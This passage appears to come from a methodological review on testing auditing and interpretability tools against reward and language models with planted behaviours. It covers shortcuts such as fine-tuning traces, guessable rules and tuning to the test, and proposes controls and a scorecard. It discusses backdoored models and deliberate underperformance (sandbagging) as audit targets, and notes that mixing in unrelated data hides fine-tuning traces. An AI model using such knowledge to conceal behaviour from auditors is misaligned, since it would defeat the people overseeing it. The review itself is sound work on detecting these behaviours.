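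A high score can also come from guessing. *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?* (Petersen, 2025) proposes negative controls as a standard baseline for causal discovery, using random graphs with the same number of links as the algorithm's output. The number has to match because reporting more links tends to raise recall, even if the links are random.

Suppose five variables have 10 possible links, ignoring direction, and 8 of them are real. An algorithm reports 8 links and gets 7 right, so its precision and recall are both 88%. A random choice of 8 links must include at least 6 real ones, because only two of the possible links are false. Of the 45 ways to choose 8 links from 10, 16 contain 7 real links and one contains all 8, so guessing does at least as well as the algorithm 38% of the time.

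The same score can be excellent on a sparser graph. Ten variables have 45 possible links. If 8 are real and the algorithm again gets 7 out of 8 right, precision and recall are still 88%. But guessing 8 links at random would get only 1.4 right on average, and 7 or more about once in 700,000 attempts.

*Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (Deng, Lee and Aragam, 2026) reports both this control and results on standardised data for its new algorithm. A random graph shows the score that pure guessing would achieve, which sort-and-regress does not, but it would not have exposed varsortability, because sort-and-regress beats random graphs easily. A random order followed by regression falls between the two, since it ignores causal direction but still uses the data to choose the links.

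### Remove the shortcut or declare it

Most of this work treats sortability as a flaw in the benchmark. Kugler and colleagues argue that it could instead be an assumption about the world, like those causal discovery already relies on. DirectLiNGAM assumes a particular kind of noise, and other algorithms assume equal noise in every variable. Researchers accept these assumptions although they often can't test them. If varsortability is 1, sorting by variance and then regressing identifies the graph just as validly as those algorithms do when their assumptions hold.

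They also cite Lohse and Wahl's *Sortability of Time Series Data* (2024) as evidence that some real data may be sortable. In such a domain, a simulator with no sortability would be unrealistic, and an algorithm that ignored variance would waste useful information. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald had already written in 2021 that researchers should use variance if it carries information about causal order. Weichwald is an author of both papers, so the two positions are closer than they may seem.

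It is hard to know when the assumption holds. Calculating the varsortability of a new dataset requires already knowing its causal graph, and changing the units can change the result. Anyone relying on the assumption needs a reason from the domain, such as variables that share a natural scale and accumulate variation over time, or evidence from similar systems with known graphs. R²-sortability doesn't depend on units, but how common it is in real data is still an open question.

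Declaring the assumption would at least make benchmark results easier to interpret. In one experiment by Kugler and colleagues, raising the minimum size of the weights in chains of 20 variables steadily improved the performance of sort-and-regress, while that of FLOP and DirectLiNGAM barely changed. A benchmark's designer could therefore improve one algorithm's ranking by changing a setting that many readers would overlook. Kugler and colleagues want researchers to vary such settings gradually and report where each algorithm starts to fail.

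### Varied tests and changing rankings

In *Position*, Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) defend simulated data against critics who consider it too artificial. They argue that it is essential because researchers know the right answers and control the conditions, and that the real problem is narrow, poorly specified experiments. One of their examples is RealCause, a tool that fits a generative model to real data and produces new datasets with known treatment effects. The original RealCause paper reported an error of 0.17 for a true effect of 4.02. When Poinsot and colleagues repeated the procedure on the same data with 20 random seeds, the average error was 0.38 and the largest was 1.77. A method that ranked best with one seed could rank among the worst with another.

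Several of the same researchers built *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025), which generates tests from a written specification called a space of interest. The specification sets the number of variables, the density of the graph, the type of causal relationship, the amount of data and the questions to ask. The program then samples many systems that fit. The researchers prove that, for discrete variables and a sufficiently flexible setting, every system in the space has some chance of appearing, although some may be extremely unlikely.

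Their main experiments compare methods for estimating the effect of a treatment, not for discovering a graph. For each setting, they sampled 500 systems and asked five questions about each. The table gives the average squared error (lower is better). DCM here stands for diffusion-based causal models, not the dynamic causal modelling used in fMRI.

| Setting | DCM | NCM | VACA | CausalNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
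| Linear relationships, 1,000 samples | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Relationships from small neural networks, 1,000 samples | 0.028 | 0.011 | 0.0090 | 0.016 |
| Larger neural systems, 50 samples | 0.078 | 0.0097 | 0.010 | 0.036 |

DCM had the lowest average error on linear systems and the highest on both kinds of neural system. A study of only linear systems and a study of only neural systems would have reached opposite conclusions about DCM. Averages also hide important failures. On the linear systems, DCM's largest error was 34, more than 200 times its average, and VACA failed to return a valid answer 53% of the time.

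*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found similar changes in ranking for causal discovery itself. It tested algorithms on 1,000 systems from standard simulators, 100 modelled on real-world operations, 100 based on scientific formulas, and real datasets. No algorithm was best on every test, and those that did well on the standard simulations did not reliably do well on the other tests.

Some newer algorithms are neural networks trained on many simulated systems. These may do well on a benchmark because its simulator resembles the one that produced their training data. Publishing a benchmark makes this worse, since developers can then train on it. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore released only half of their simulated systems and kept the rest for future tests.

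## Checking the test itself for shortcuts

A tool could find every planted rule and still reveal nothing about an ordinary reward model if it relied on something that only models with planted rules have. In causal discovery, sort-and-regress recovered simulated graphs by using a pattern of variances that real data may not share. Studies of language models with planted behaviors have found several such shortcuts, and most of them could also affect tests on reward models.

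### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Experimenters usually plant a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on data about a single subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that this training changes the model's activations, even on unrelated text, in ways that reveal the subject.

The researchers ran 10,000 passages of web text through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then interpreted this average difference in two ways. Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt and records which words the model predicts next. Steering adds the difference to the model's activations while it writes. For a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope returned words such as "stocks", "options"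 and "investments". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling risk and buying high-growth stocks.

An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what 33 language models with planted behaviors had been trained to do. Another model graded its answers from 1 to 5. An answer with roughly the right subject got a 2, and a 4 or 5 required specific details.

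| What the agent could use | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Traces only | 82% | 24% |
| Traces and 5 questions to the model | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions to the model, no traces | 39% | 1% |

The agent did twice as well with white-box traces alone as with 50 questions. But ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace, so the method would reveal little about preferences a model acquired that way.

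Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so the model can reduce its loss by always leaning towards that subject. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along the trace with the original model's values. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text. The third became slightly worse on web text, by about as much as when they replaced activations along an unrelated direction.

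Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. Adding just 4,000 unrelated passages to 40,000 training documents made a large difference, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In one small Llama model, however, the traces disappeared only when the mixing also weakened the planted beliefs. Mixing may also leave other clues, since Szablewski and colleagues found that it had no consistent effect on activation oracles.

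An ordinary reward model learns its preferences together from varied comparisons, so one fine-tuned only on list comparisons might carry a trace of lists that an ordinary one would not. A reward model can't write words, but experimenters could look for the trace by inserting the activation difference into the language model that the reward model was built from. We don't know whether they would find readable traces. The possibility of such a trace is another reason to alter the original preference data and train from the start.

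### Rules that an investigator could guess

*AuditBench* has 14 possible behaviours, and the agent succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. Someone who knew the list but never saw a model could submit the same ten behaviours every time and be right for 10/14 (about 71%) of the models. The best tool in the original comparison reached 58.0%.

Sheshadri and colleagues did not give their agent the list, so it could not have used this strategy, but it could still guess from what it had read. They told it in the instructions that someone had planted a concerning behaviour, and the 14 behaviours include well-known worries such as flattery and deferring to users who are wrong. If ten stock guesses covered four of the 14, the agent would succeed 29% of the time, not far below the 35.5% for an agent that could chat with the model. Every configuration included chat, so the results don't show how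 much of that 35.5% came from guessing. To find out, the researchers would need to run the same agent with the same instructions and ten guesses, but no access to the model.

Instructions can also suggest answers. One *AuditBench* prompt, used to test tools without an investigator, gives a model that inserts arguments for nuclear energy into unrelated conversations as an example of a suitably specific answer. The auditor in *Distill to Detect* repeatedly reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy that nobody had planted. If its prompt contained a similar example, that could explain the false alarms.

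*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports clear evidence of memorised answers. The researchers had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 run experiments to explain what the parts of a language model do, then compared its explanations with published human analyses of six tasks. The agent did fairly well, but when they asked Claude about one of these tasks without any experiments, it listed the parts and their functions from memory. For another task, it guessed roughly the right algorithm. The agent had shown little sign of memorisation in its work, because it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly used its own terms and still made mistakes.

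Rules planted in reward models are especially easy to guess because reward models have only a few well-known biases. A language model asked for ten likely ones would probably name length, lists, bold type and flattery. The list rule is convenient for explaining these tests but would be a poor choice for a real one. If experimenters instead draw a rule at random from 200 attributes, and the investigator has no reason to favour any of them, ten guesses will include the right one 5% of the time.

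### Rules that are easier than natural ones

Whether a tool appears useful can depend on how complex the planted rules are. In *Pando*, on models without explanations, an auditor given only ten answers predicted 94.4% of new answers correctly when the rule used one field. Relevance patching raised this only to 96.6%, because there was little room for improvement. With two fields, accuracy rose from 83.9% to 90.4%. With four, it rose from 57.2% to 60.8%, not much better than guessing with or without patching. A benchmark with only one-field rules would therefore have hidden most of the tool's benefit, and one with only two-field rules would have exaggerated it.

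Planting only strong rules also hides how often a tool misses weak ones. Suppose the score gaps between the two responses in counterfactual pairs have a standard deviation of 2 points, apart from the effect of the planted rule. With n pairs, the average gap has a standard error of 2/√n. A planted bonus of 1 point is two standard errors above zero with 16 pairs, but a bonus of 0.25 points needs 256 pairs to reach the same level. A tool that uses 50 pairs would nearly always detect the 1-point bonus and usually miss the smaller one.

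Experimenters can avoid this by first measuring the clean model's preferences, then planting bonuses of similar size on features that are about as common. They can also include some rules that apply only to certain prompts.

### Answers built into the tool

In *Pando*, the auditor knows that the rule must use some of ten named fields, so always naming all ten can score well. On four-field rules, this fixed answer would have 100% recall and 40% precision, for an F1 of 57%. The auditor with relevance patching scored 56.7% on these rules, no better than the fixed answer, which ignores the model. The auditor with only ten answers scored 34.0%. Over all four depths, the fixed answer would average 39%, far below the 78.4% for relevance patching, so the main result stands.

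A tool that only ranks named attributes will do better in a test that supplies the right names than in a real audit, where nobody has a complete list of the attributes the reward model might favour. Autoencoders can have the same advantage. In the original auditing game, the teams' autoencoders had trained on text that included the planted documents.

The answer may also be in the text that the tool describes. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studied tools in which one language model describes another's activations. The questions were about facts related to things named in the input, such as a country's currency. With Llama 3, the better tool was right 64% of the time on average, and the same model also scored 64% when given the input text instead of the activations. With Ministral, the tool scored 61%, while the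 model scored 68% from the text alone. The benchmark therefore couldn't show that the tool had learned anything from the activations beyond what was in the text. Such a tool could likewise mention lists when describing a response with bullets simply because the bullets are there, which is also why a probe would detect them.

Tuning can also build answers into a tool, though more gradually. Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their tools' settings on 12 models, which covered six behaviours. Another 12 models had the same behaviours but different training against confession, so 24 of the 56 models had a behaviour used in tuning. Choosing the best of several settings inflates a score even if the settings are equally good. Suppose that each of 11 settings would find the rule in half of all models, and experimenters try them all on 12 models. If the results are independent, the best setting will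 score about 72% on average. The inflation is usually smaller in practice, because similar settings tend to succeed on the same models.

In *Pando*, the AI agent that tried to improve the auditor worked only on car models without explanations. The final auditor beat relevance patching by 2.0 points on those models, 1.4 points in the other two scenarios and 0.8 points on models with false explanations. Tuning the auditor to those car models would produce this pattern, although the differences are within the margin of error.

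New random seeds don't solve the problem. Ferdous and Gani tuned causal discovery algorithms against the true graph, then tested them on data generated from the same graph with new noise, and they warn that the resulting scores are optimistic. The equivalent mistake with planted reward models would be to tune a tool on one list model and test it on another that differs only in its training seed.

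### Controls

The following controls cover these shortcuts:

| Control | How to run it | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | Use the tool on a model prepared in the same way, without the rule | False alarms |
| Model fine-tuned on unrelated data | Give the clean model the same amount of extra training on another subject | A tool that detects fine-tuning in general |
| Shuffled tool output | Give the investigator the output from a model with a different rule | Success that doesn't depend on the tool |
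| Investigator with no access | Keep the instructions and number of guesses, but remove the model and the tool | Guessing and memorised answers |
| Trivial baseline | Write a simple program that uses only the suspected shortcut | A test that the shortcut alone can pass |
| Rules held back until the end | Fix all settings before anyone uses the tool on these rules | Tuning to the test |

A clean model is a harder test for false alarms if it has harmless oddities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest to detect language models that deliberately underperform. The organisers also built three harmless models. One didn't underperform but had the same quirks as a model that did: it overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions. An auditor who treated strange behaviour as proof would have wrongly flagged it as underperforming.

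For the list model, experimenters could also use a balanced control like the one described earlier, in which lists win half of the comparisons. If a tool reports that the control model rewards lists, it is probably responding to the subject of the training data.

Haklay and colleagues ran a version of the shuffling control. They replaced an increasing share of each tool's output with a random rearrangement of the same results. Accuracy barely changed until the random share exceeded 70%, then fell sharply, so the agent wasn't working from memory alone. Its accuracy at lower noise levels is harder to interpret, because the agent could have relied on memory or on the remaining signal.

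Shuffling can also leave some of the real signal in place. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) studied a steering direction computed by averaging many differences between paired activations. To make control directions, they randomly reversed the signs of the differences and averaged again. If the differences all lie roughly along one line, the new average will often lie along it too. It will be shorter, but rescaling it to match the real direction's strength undoes that. About a quarter of the 320 control directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one. The four that had a larger effect than the real direction all had similarities above 0.8.

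The same problem could occur with a sparse autoencoder. If experimenters only shuffle the order of the features it reports for the list model, "bulleted lists" will still be among them. Output from a model with a different planted rule is a safer control.

A trivial baseline for fine-tuning traces could report the word closest to the average activation difference. If this does as well as a sophisticated tool, the test can't show that the tool does anything more. Szablewski and colleagues ran a similar check for black-box clues by having a language model read ordinary responses from their planted models and guess the habit. It guessed correctly for some of the models fixated on submarines, so the researchers excluded those models from the main comparison of white-box tools.

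### How far the older fields apply

Several lessons from simulated brain networks and causal graphs have parallels in planted language models. Their application to reward models is still a conjecture.

| Lesson from the older fields | Counterpart in planted-rule tests | Status of the parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Variance reveals causal order in simulated graphs | Fine-tuning traces reveal the planted rule | Demonstrated in language models |
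| Random graphs can score well | An investigator can score well without access to the model's internals | Demonstrated in language models |
| Standardising removes one clue but leaves others | Mixing in unrelated data weakens traces but may not affect other tools | Demonstrated in language models |
| Simulator settings change the ranking of methods | Planting methods change the ranking of tools | Demonstrated in language models |
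| Similar input to every brain region helps Patel's tau | Similar bonuses for every rule help tools suited to that size | Conjecture |
| Badly drawn brain regions create false connections | Badly labelled features create false findings | Conjecture |

The analogy is limited because researchers in simulated fMRI and causal discovery wrote the equations that produced all the data. A planted reward model is a real trained network, and the experimenters chose only one of its many preferences. The others come from ordinary training and might hide the planted rule or be mistaken for it. They make the background more realistic, but the experimenters have no complete list of the model's preferences to check a tool's findings against.

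Experimenters can also intervene freely in a planted model. Simulators allow interventions too, and the one by Ferdous and Gani can replay the same random noise with one value changed. But a simulator's results follow from equations its designers wrote, while an intervention in a trained network can reveal something the experimenters didn't put there or expect.

To test directly whether a tool relies on fine-tuning traces, experimenters could remove the trace from the list model's activations, using the replacement method from Minder and colleagues. They would also need to confirm that a list still earns about 1 point, because removing the trace could damage the rule. If the tool now fails to find the rule, it probably depended on the trace. Standardising the data in causal discovery similarly removed the variance clue and left the graph unchanged.

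### Does failure on an easy test predict failure on a hard one?

*Pando* argues that its negative results should apply to real audits, because a tool that can't find a small decision tree over ten named fields is unlikely to find a subtle preference in a larger model. This is reasonable if the test is easier than a real audit in every way that affects the tool's performance, but models with planted rules can also be harder to interpret than ordinary ones.

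The logit lens may have done poorly in *Pando* partly because fine-tuning had damaged the models. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 of the models that Szablewski and colleagues had built. The logit lens revealed the planted habit more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61). Two models trained on false facts about baking showed the planted behaviour equally often, but the logit lens produced fewer relevant words for the one that had started to repeat itself in ordinary conversation. When the researchers retrained 80 of the *Pando* models, the logit lens tended to improve most where general ability had recovered most. These are correlations, and they don't show that the logit lens would beat having no tool on an undamaged model.

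A tool may also fail because it doesn't suit the test. *Pando* used autoencoders trained on the model before fine-tuning, but an auditor could train one on the reward model under investigation. Similarly, Granger causality failed on NetSim but worked on the corrected rat scans.

A failure is also hard to interpret if no tool could have passed the test. Luo and colleagues therefore ran their test on a steering direction that should clearly work, one that makes a model continue English text in French, and it passed in both models they tried. For the list model, experimenters could insert the correct answer into the tool's usual output. If the investigator still doesn't report lists, the problem is with the investigator or the scoring. This objection applies less to *Pando*, because relevance patching improved accuracy, so its auditor could use at least one kind of internal evidence.

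## Checking tools on reward models with no planted rule

A tool that relies on traces left by narrow fine-tuning may find planted rules but fail on an ordinary reward model. Tools therefore also need checking on reward models with no planted rule, much as fMRI researchers used the recordings from epileptic rats to check their simulations.

Without a planted rule, researchers can still partly check a tool in three ways. They can measure a bias in a separate experiment and see whether the tool detects it. They can use the tool's explanation to predict how an edit to a response will change its score, then compare the prediction with the actual change. They can also remove whatever the tool identifies as the source of a bias and see whether the bias disappears. None of these checks gives a complete list of the model's preferences, so researchers can measure recall only for biases they already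 know about.

### Biases measured in separate experiments

The biases that Wang and colleagues found by searching Skywork-V2-8B are one possible answer key. Fein and colleagues provide a broader one because they measured the same five biases in five reward models, four recent and one older.

The length bias test used school maths questions. Each had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. The older model preferred the correct answer 50% of the time when it was short and 84% when it was long. The four newer models preferred it 75% to 85% of the time when it was short, but only 56% to 71% when it was long. Their developers had tried to remove the preference for length and may have overcorrected.

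A tool that reported a preference for long answers in all five models would therefore be wrong about four of them, at least on maths. But on a general benchmark, scores rose with length in all five models (rank correlations from 0.27 to 0.61). The two results are compatible because the longer answers in the benchmark may also be better. The maths experiment is the better test of the tool because it holds correctness fixed, but it covers only one kind of prompt.

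The other four biases were:

- **Overconfidence.** Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The models also usually preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged one.
- **Answer order.** Accuracy on multiple-choice questions depended on where the correct option appeared in the list.
- **Sycophancy.** On questions a model could otherwise answer correctly, it preferred the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time when the user had suggested it.
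- **Model-specific style.** Scores were weakly correlated with how typical a response was of a particular language model, compared with other language models. The average correlation was about 0.1, ignoring the sign, and the largest was 0.37.

The evidence for style bias is the weakest, because nobody edited the style while keeping the content fixed. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The scores may reflect a bias toward that model's style, or such text may be better.

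### Adding and removing a claimed behaviour

RewardExplainer, which He and colleagues released in September 2026, tests explanations by editing responses. A language model is given a prompt and two responses, along with which one the reward model scored higher, and lists behaviours that might explain the difference. Another language model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower the score. The explanation passes only if both scores move as predicted.

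The system also uses this test to train its explainer. The explainer first learns to imitate GPT-4o's explanations of 4,825 response pairs. It then proposes behaviours for 4,000 pairs and learns to prefer claims that passed the test over those that failed.

He and colleagues compared it with contrastive explanations, a method from *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024). That method edits responses to change broad attributes from a fixed list, such as clarity, and records how the reward model's preference changes. GPT-4o chose three attributes from the list for each of 300 new response pairs. The table gives the percentage of claims that passed both edits. Ranges cover three versions of the explainer, each built on a different language model.

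| Source of the claims | FsfairX | Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 21 | 23 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 35 | 38 |
| RewardExplainer before training on test results | 32–33 | 25–28 | 36–40 |
| RewardExplainer after that training | 44–48 | 38–41 | 43–45 |

RewardExplainer did about twice as well as contrastive explanations, but more than half of its claims failed. The table includes no negative control. If the two edits for an irrelevant claim each raised or lowered the score at random, independently of each other, 25% of irrelevant claims would pass.

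Most of RewardExplainer's advantage comes from the first edit, which adds the behaviour. This edit raised the score for 53% to 65% of its claims, compared with 25% to 30% for contrastive explanations. For both methods, roughly three-quarters of the claims that passed the first edit also passed the second. Random edits should raise the score about half the time, so 25% to 30% is surprisingly low, possibly because many of the broad attributes didn't distinguish the two responses and those claims failed before anyone could test an edit.

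The comparison also favours RewardExplainer because only its explainer was trained on the results of this test. He and colleagues used new response pairs and a different rewriting model for the evaluation, which reduces the problem. But the explainer could still have learned to name behaviours that easily pass the test, whether or not they are the reason for a score.

The 91.6% accuracy at predicting preferences doesn't show that the reward model uses the claimed behaviour. In that test, a language model reads the claimed behaviour and picks the response that shows more of it. The explainer's input already included which response had won, so any accurate description of a difference between the two would pass, even if that difference didn't affect the reward model's scores.

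### How a wrong explanation can pass both edits

An edit may change more than the claimed behaviour. In one example, the prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the weaker response is unclear about whether they can. The claimed behaviour is answering the question directly before giving context. To add it, the rewriter inserted "No—cattle cannot fly", and the score rose by 2.7 points. But this also gave the response a clear, correct answer, so the score may have risen because of correctness rather than directness. To remove the behaviour from the stronger response, the rewriter kept the correct answer but moved it to the end of a sentence, and the score fell by only 1.3 points.

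Several claims can also pass because of the same underlying change. In another prompt, the user asks whether a MacBook has three or four legs. The weaker response says four, and the stronger one says that laptops don't have legs. Three claims passed: explaining what the object is, clarifying the context, and describing its physical structure. Adding these behaviours separately raised the score by 1.5, 5.6 and 5.7 points. These increases total 12.8 points, but the gap between the original responses was only 6.7, so the three effects can't be separate parts of that gap. Each edit may have raised the score mainly by correcting the mistake about the legs.

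The test also doesn't account for effect size. For a prompt about waves, the claimed behaviour was asking the user which type of wave they meant. Adding this question raised the score by 2.5 points, partly because it replaced an irrelevant one about the moon. Removing it lowered the score by only 0.3, yet the claim still passed. A minimum effect size would help, although researchers would have to scale it to each model.

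The list model shows how a wrong rule could pass even with a minimum effect size. Suppose a tool claims that the model rewards answers that separate their main points. A rewriter would probably add this behaviour by using bullets, which raises the score by 1, and remove it by deleting them, which lowers the score by 1. The claim would pass even though the planted rule is about bullets. Running RewardExplainer on models with planted rules would show how often the claims that pass are correct.

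### Repairing the model

If a tool has correctly located a bias inside the model, removing that part should reduce the bias without harming other judgements. Fein and colleagues tested this by averaging the model's final internal state over responses with the bias feature and over responses without it. The difference between the averages gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then removed the part of each state h that lies along p:

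h′ = h − (p·h)p.

If the reward head is linear, with weights w, removing the direction p subtracts (p·h)(w·p) from the score. Suppose w·p is −0.5, and p·h is 4 for a long response and 1 for a short one. Removing the direction then raises the long response's score by 2 points and the short one's by 0.5, so the long response gains 1.5 points relative to the short one.

The results for three of the biases, in percentage points, were:

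| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with long correct answers minus accuracy with short ones, older model | +34 | +1 |
| The same difference, four newer models | −8 to −25 | −3 to −6 |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | 9 to 31 | −4 to 2 |
| Variation in accuracy between answer positions, maths questions | 8 to 28 | 4 to 16 |

The repair removed most of the length bias in every model except Skywork-V2-8B, where the difference shrank only from −7.5 to −5.5. It almost eliminated the penalty for hedging. It greatly reduced the effect of answer order in the older model but barely changed it in two of the newer ones. Removing the length, order and hedging directions together lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

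Even the successful correction for hedging weakened a reasonable preference for direct answers. Before the correction, when the newer models could identify the right answer, they scored the direct version above the hedged one at least 85% of the time. Afterward, this fell to between 56% and 77%, depending on the model and dataset.

Sycophancy was much harder to correct. On one set of questions, removing the sycophancy direction from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model reduced agreement with users' wrong suggestions from 37% to 16%. But when the model was wrong and the user was right, agreement also fell, from 57% to 17%. The direction seems to represent agreement in general, not just harmful agreement. Fein and colleagues expect model-specific style to be hard to correct this way too.

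In this method, the layers that compute h don't change. With a linear head, the repair has the same effect as editing the head's weights. The repair shows that the score depends on something that differs between long and short responses, but not that this something is length, because longer responses also contain more explanation and repetition.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders for a similar repair. They wrote 500 responses in two versions, one with Markdown formatting and one in plain text. They looked for autoencoder features that were consistently more active on the formatted version and switched off the top ten. One candidate feature activated on the double asterisks that mark bold type. They selected the features without using the reward model's scores, so only switching the features off tests whether the scores depend on them.

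Here are the average accuracies for six reward models:

| Which response has better formatting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Neither | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| The incorrect one | 46.2% | 53.5% |

If formatting had no effect, accuracy would be about the same in all three rows. The difference between the first and last rows fell from 42 points to 30, so the repair removed less than a third of it. The rest could come from formatting features that the method missed or from other differences in style.

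Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference in activations between formatted and plain text. In one Skywork model, this raised accuracy in the hardest comparisons from 47% to 82% but reduced it in the easiest from 89% to 21%, because the model had started to favour plain text. Looking only at the hardest comparisons would therefore have been misleading. Fein and colleagues corrected several biases without a sparse autoencoder, so Sun and colleagues go too far in concluding that effective repairs require one. An important difference between the two simple methods is that Sun and colleagues subtracted the same amount from every response at several layers, while Fein and colleagues removed an amount that depended on the response, just before the model computed the score.

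A repair can also improve a model for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for neurons whose activity correlated with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type or words shared with the prompt, and replaced each one's activity with its median value. In the FsfairX reward model, this affected fewer than 0.1% of neurons. Language models trained on the repaired model's choices won more comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of response quality. For one, the win rate rose from 49.7% to 51.2%.

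But by the researchers' own measure, the repaired reward model was no less biased. It chose the longer response in 63.4% of pairs, compared with 63.2% before, and its preference for bold type also rose slightly. So the better win rate doesn't show that the neurons caused the biases, or even that the repair reduced them. The method did reduce most of the biases in a second reward model, where it changed about 20 times as large a share of the neurons.

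He and colleagues used a control that helps with this problem when they tested RewardExplainer. They added behaviours it had identified to rejected responses, then fine-tuned the reward models to keep rejecting them. Accuracy on a benchmark of reward model exploits rose by 7.6 points for FsfairX, 8.5 for RM-Mistral and 1.0 for the Skywork model. The control, fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary preference data, produced 60% to 71% of these gains, so only the remainder can count as evidence for the explanations.

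Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. When Shinoda and colleagues subtracted points for length, a language model trained on the resulting choices wrote shorter answers but used more exclamation marks, an average of 0.66 per answer instead of 0.50. After correcting one bias, researchers should therefore measure other known biases too.

### When a label doesn't match what the model measures

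Some reward models come with explanations built in. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, which gives each response 19 scores with names such as helpfulness and verbosity. A small additional network sets how much each score counts for a given prompt. The developers added one linear layer to an existing reward model and fitted it to produce the 19 scores.

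An informal audit was meant to check whether these names were accurate. On 800 ordinary preference pairs, the response people chose had the higher verbosity score 39% of the time and the higher complexity score 38% of the time. These percentages don't show whether the names are accurate. If people chose the less verbose response in 61% of the pairs, a perfect measure of verbosity would also get 39%.

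The audit then used pairs of responses that human raters had given very different ratings for one quality and similar ratings for four others. On these pairs, the verbosity score identified the more verbose response 95% of the time. The complexity score was right 86% of the time, though on only 35 pairs, and the helpfulness score was right 67% of the time. The verbosity label seems accurate, and the helpfulness label is more doubtful. An accurate label doesn't mean ArmoRM rewards the quality, because that depends on the weight it gives the score for each prompt.

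Labels that researchers add afterwards can be even less reliable. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (August 2026) looked for features of good reasoning in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They collected 1,000 solutions that had earned high rewards during reinforcement learning and 1,000 that had earned low ones. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations for these solutions and kept the features that best distinguished the two groups.

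The selected features separated the groups well, with a silhouette score of 0.79 (1 means perfectly distinct clusters and 0 means overlapping ones). With all 16,384 features, the score was only 0.005. The high score is partly due to selection, because the researchers chose the features for how well they separated these same solutions.

The high-reward and low-reward solutions also differed in ways that have little to do with reasoning. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones, and their median lengths were 1,211 and 453 words. A simple classifier given only the words, not the activations, ranked a high-reward solution above a low-reward one 75% of the time on new examples. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete.

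This is strong evidence against calling them reasoning features, but weaker evidence for calling them completeness features. A classifier that used only length, the presence of a boxed answer and whether the reasoning section was properly closed ranked about 70% of the pairs correctly, with a large margin of error. Removing words related to the answer's format barely affected the text classifier, so the groups must also have differed in other vocabulary. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare correct and incorrect solutions that are all complete and about the same length. The same control would be useful for a reward model, where a feature named "good reasoning" might also respond to any answer that looks finished.

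## What a scorecard should report

A result such as "the tool found 80% of the planted rules" is hard to interpret without details of the test. The test could have covered ten models or a thousand. The rules could have been fixed opening phrases, which are easy to find, and the investigator could have had ten guesses at each one. A scorecard reports these details in the same form for every tool, which also makes it harder to leave out unfavourable results.

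| Item | Error it prevents | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Planted rules and planting method | Comparing tools on rules of different difficulty | Common |
| Manipulation check | Blaming a tool for missing a rule the model never learned | Common |
| Access and query budget | Crediting a tool with what extra queries revealed | Common |
| Recovery at all four levels | Counting a vague hint as knowledge of the whole rule | One or two levels; all four are a new proposal |
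| Gain over a black-box investigator with the same budget | Crediting internal access with what scores alone would reveal | Some studies |
| False alarms on clean models | Trusting a tool that reports a rule in every model | Rare |
| Results by planting method and rule type | Generalising from one kind of planted model | Some studies |
| Worst case as well as average | Letting easy rules hide complete failures | New proposal |
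| Results on unplanted models | Assuming that success on planted models carries over | Some studies |
| Who knew the answer | Mistaking hints or tuning for discovery | Some human audits; a new proposal for automated tests |

*Pando* comes closest to a full scorecard, although it covers language models. It reports everything in the table down to the black-box comparison, with recovery at two of the four levels. But its auditor always knows that a rule exists, and the investigator in *AuditBench* must submit ten guesses. Neither can conclude that a model has no planted rule, so neither test produces a false alarm rate. For reward models, Wang and colleagues report the planted attributes, intervals for recall and results on an unplanted model, but their recall test had no clean model either.

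The scorecard's description of the rules should include the range of bonuses, frequencies and conditions that the testers sampled from. This range is similar to the space of interest that Panayiotou and colleagues use for causal benchmarks.

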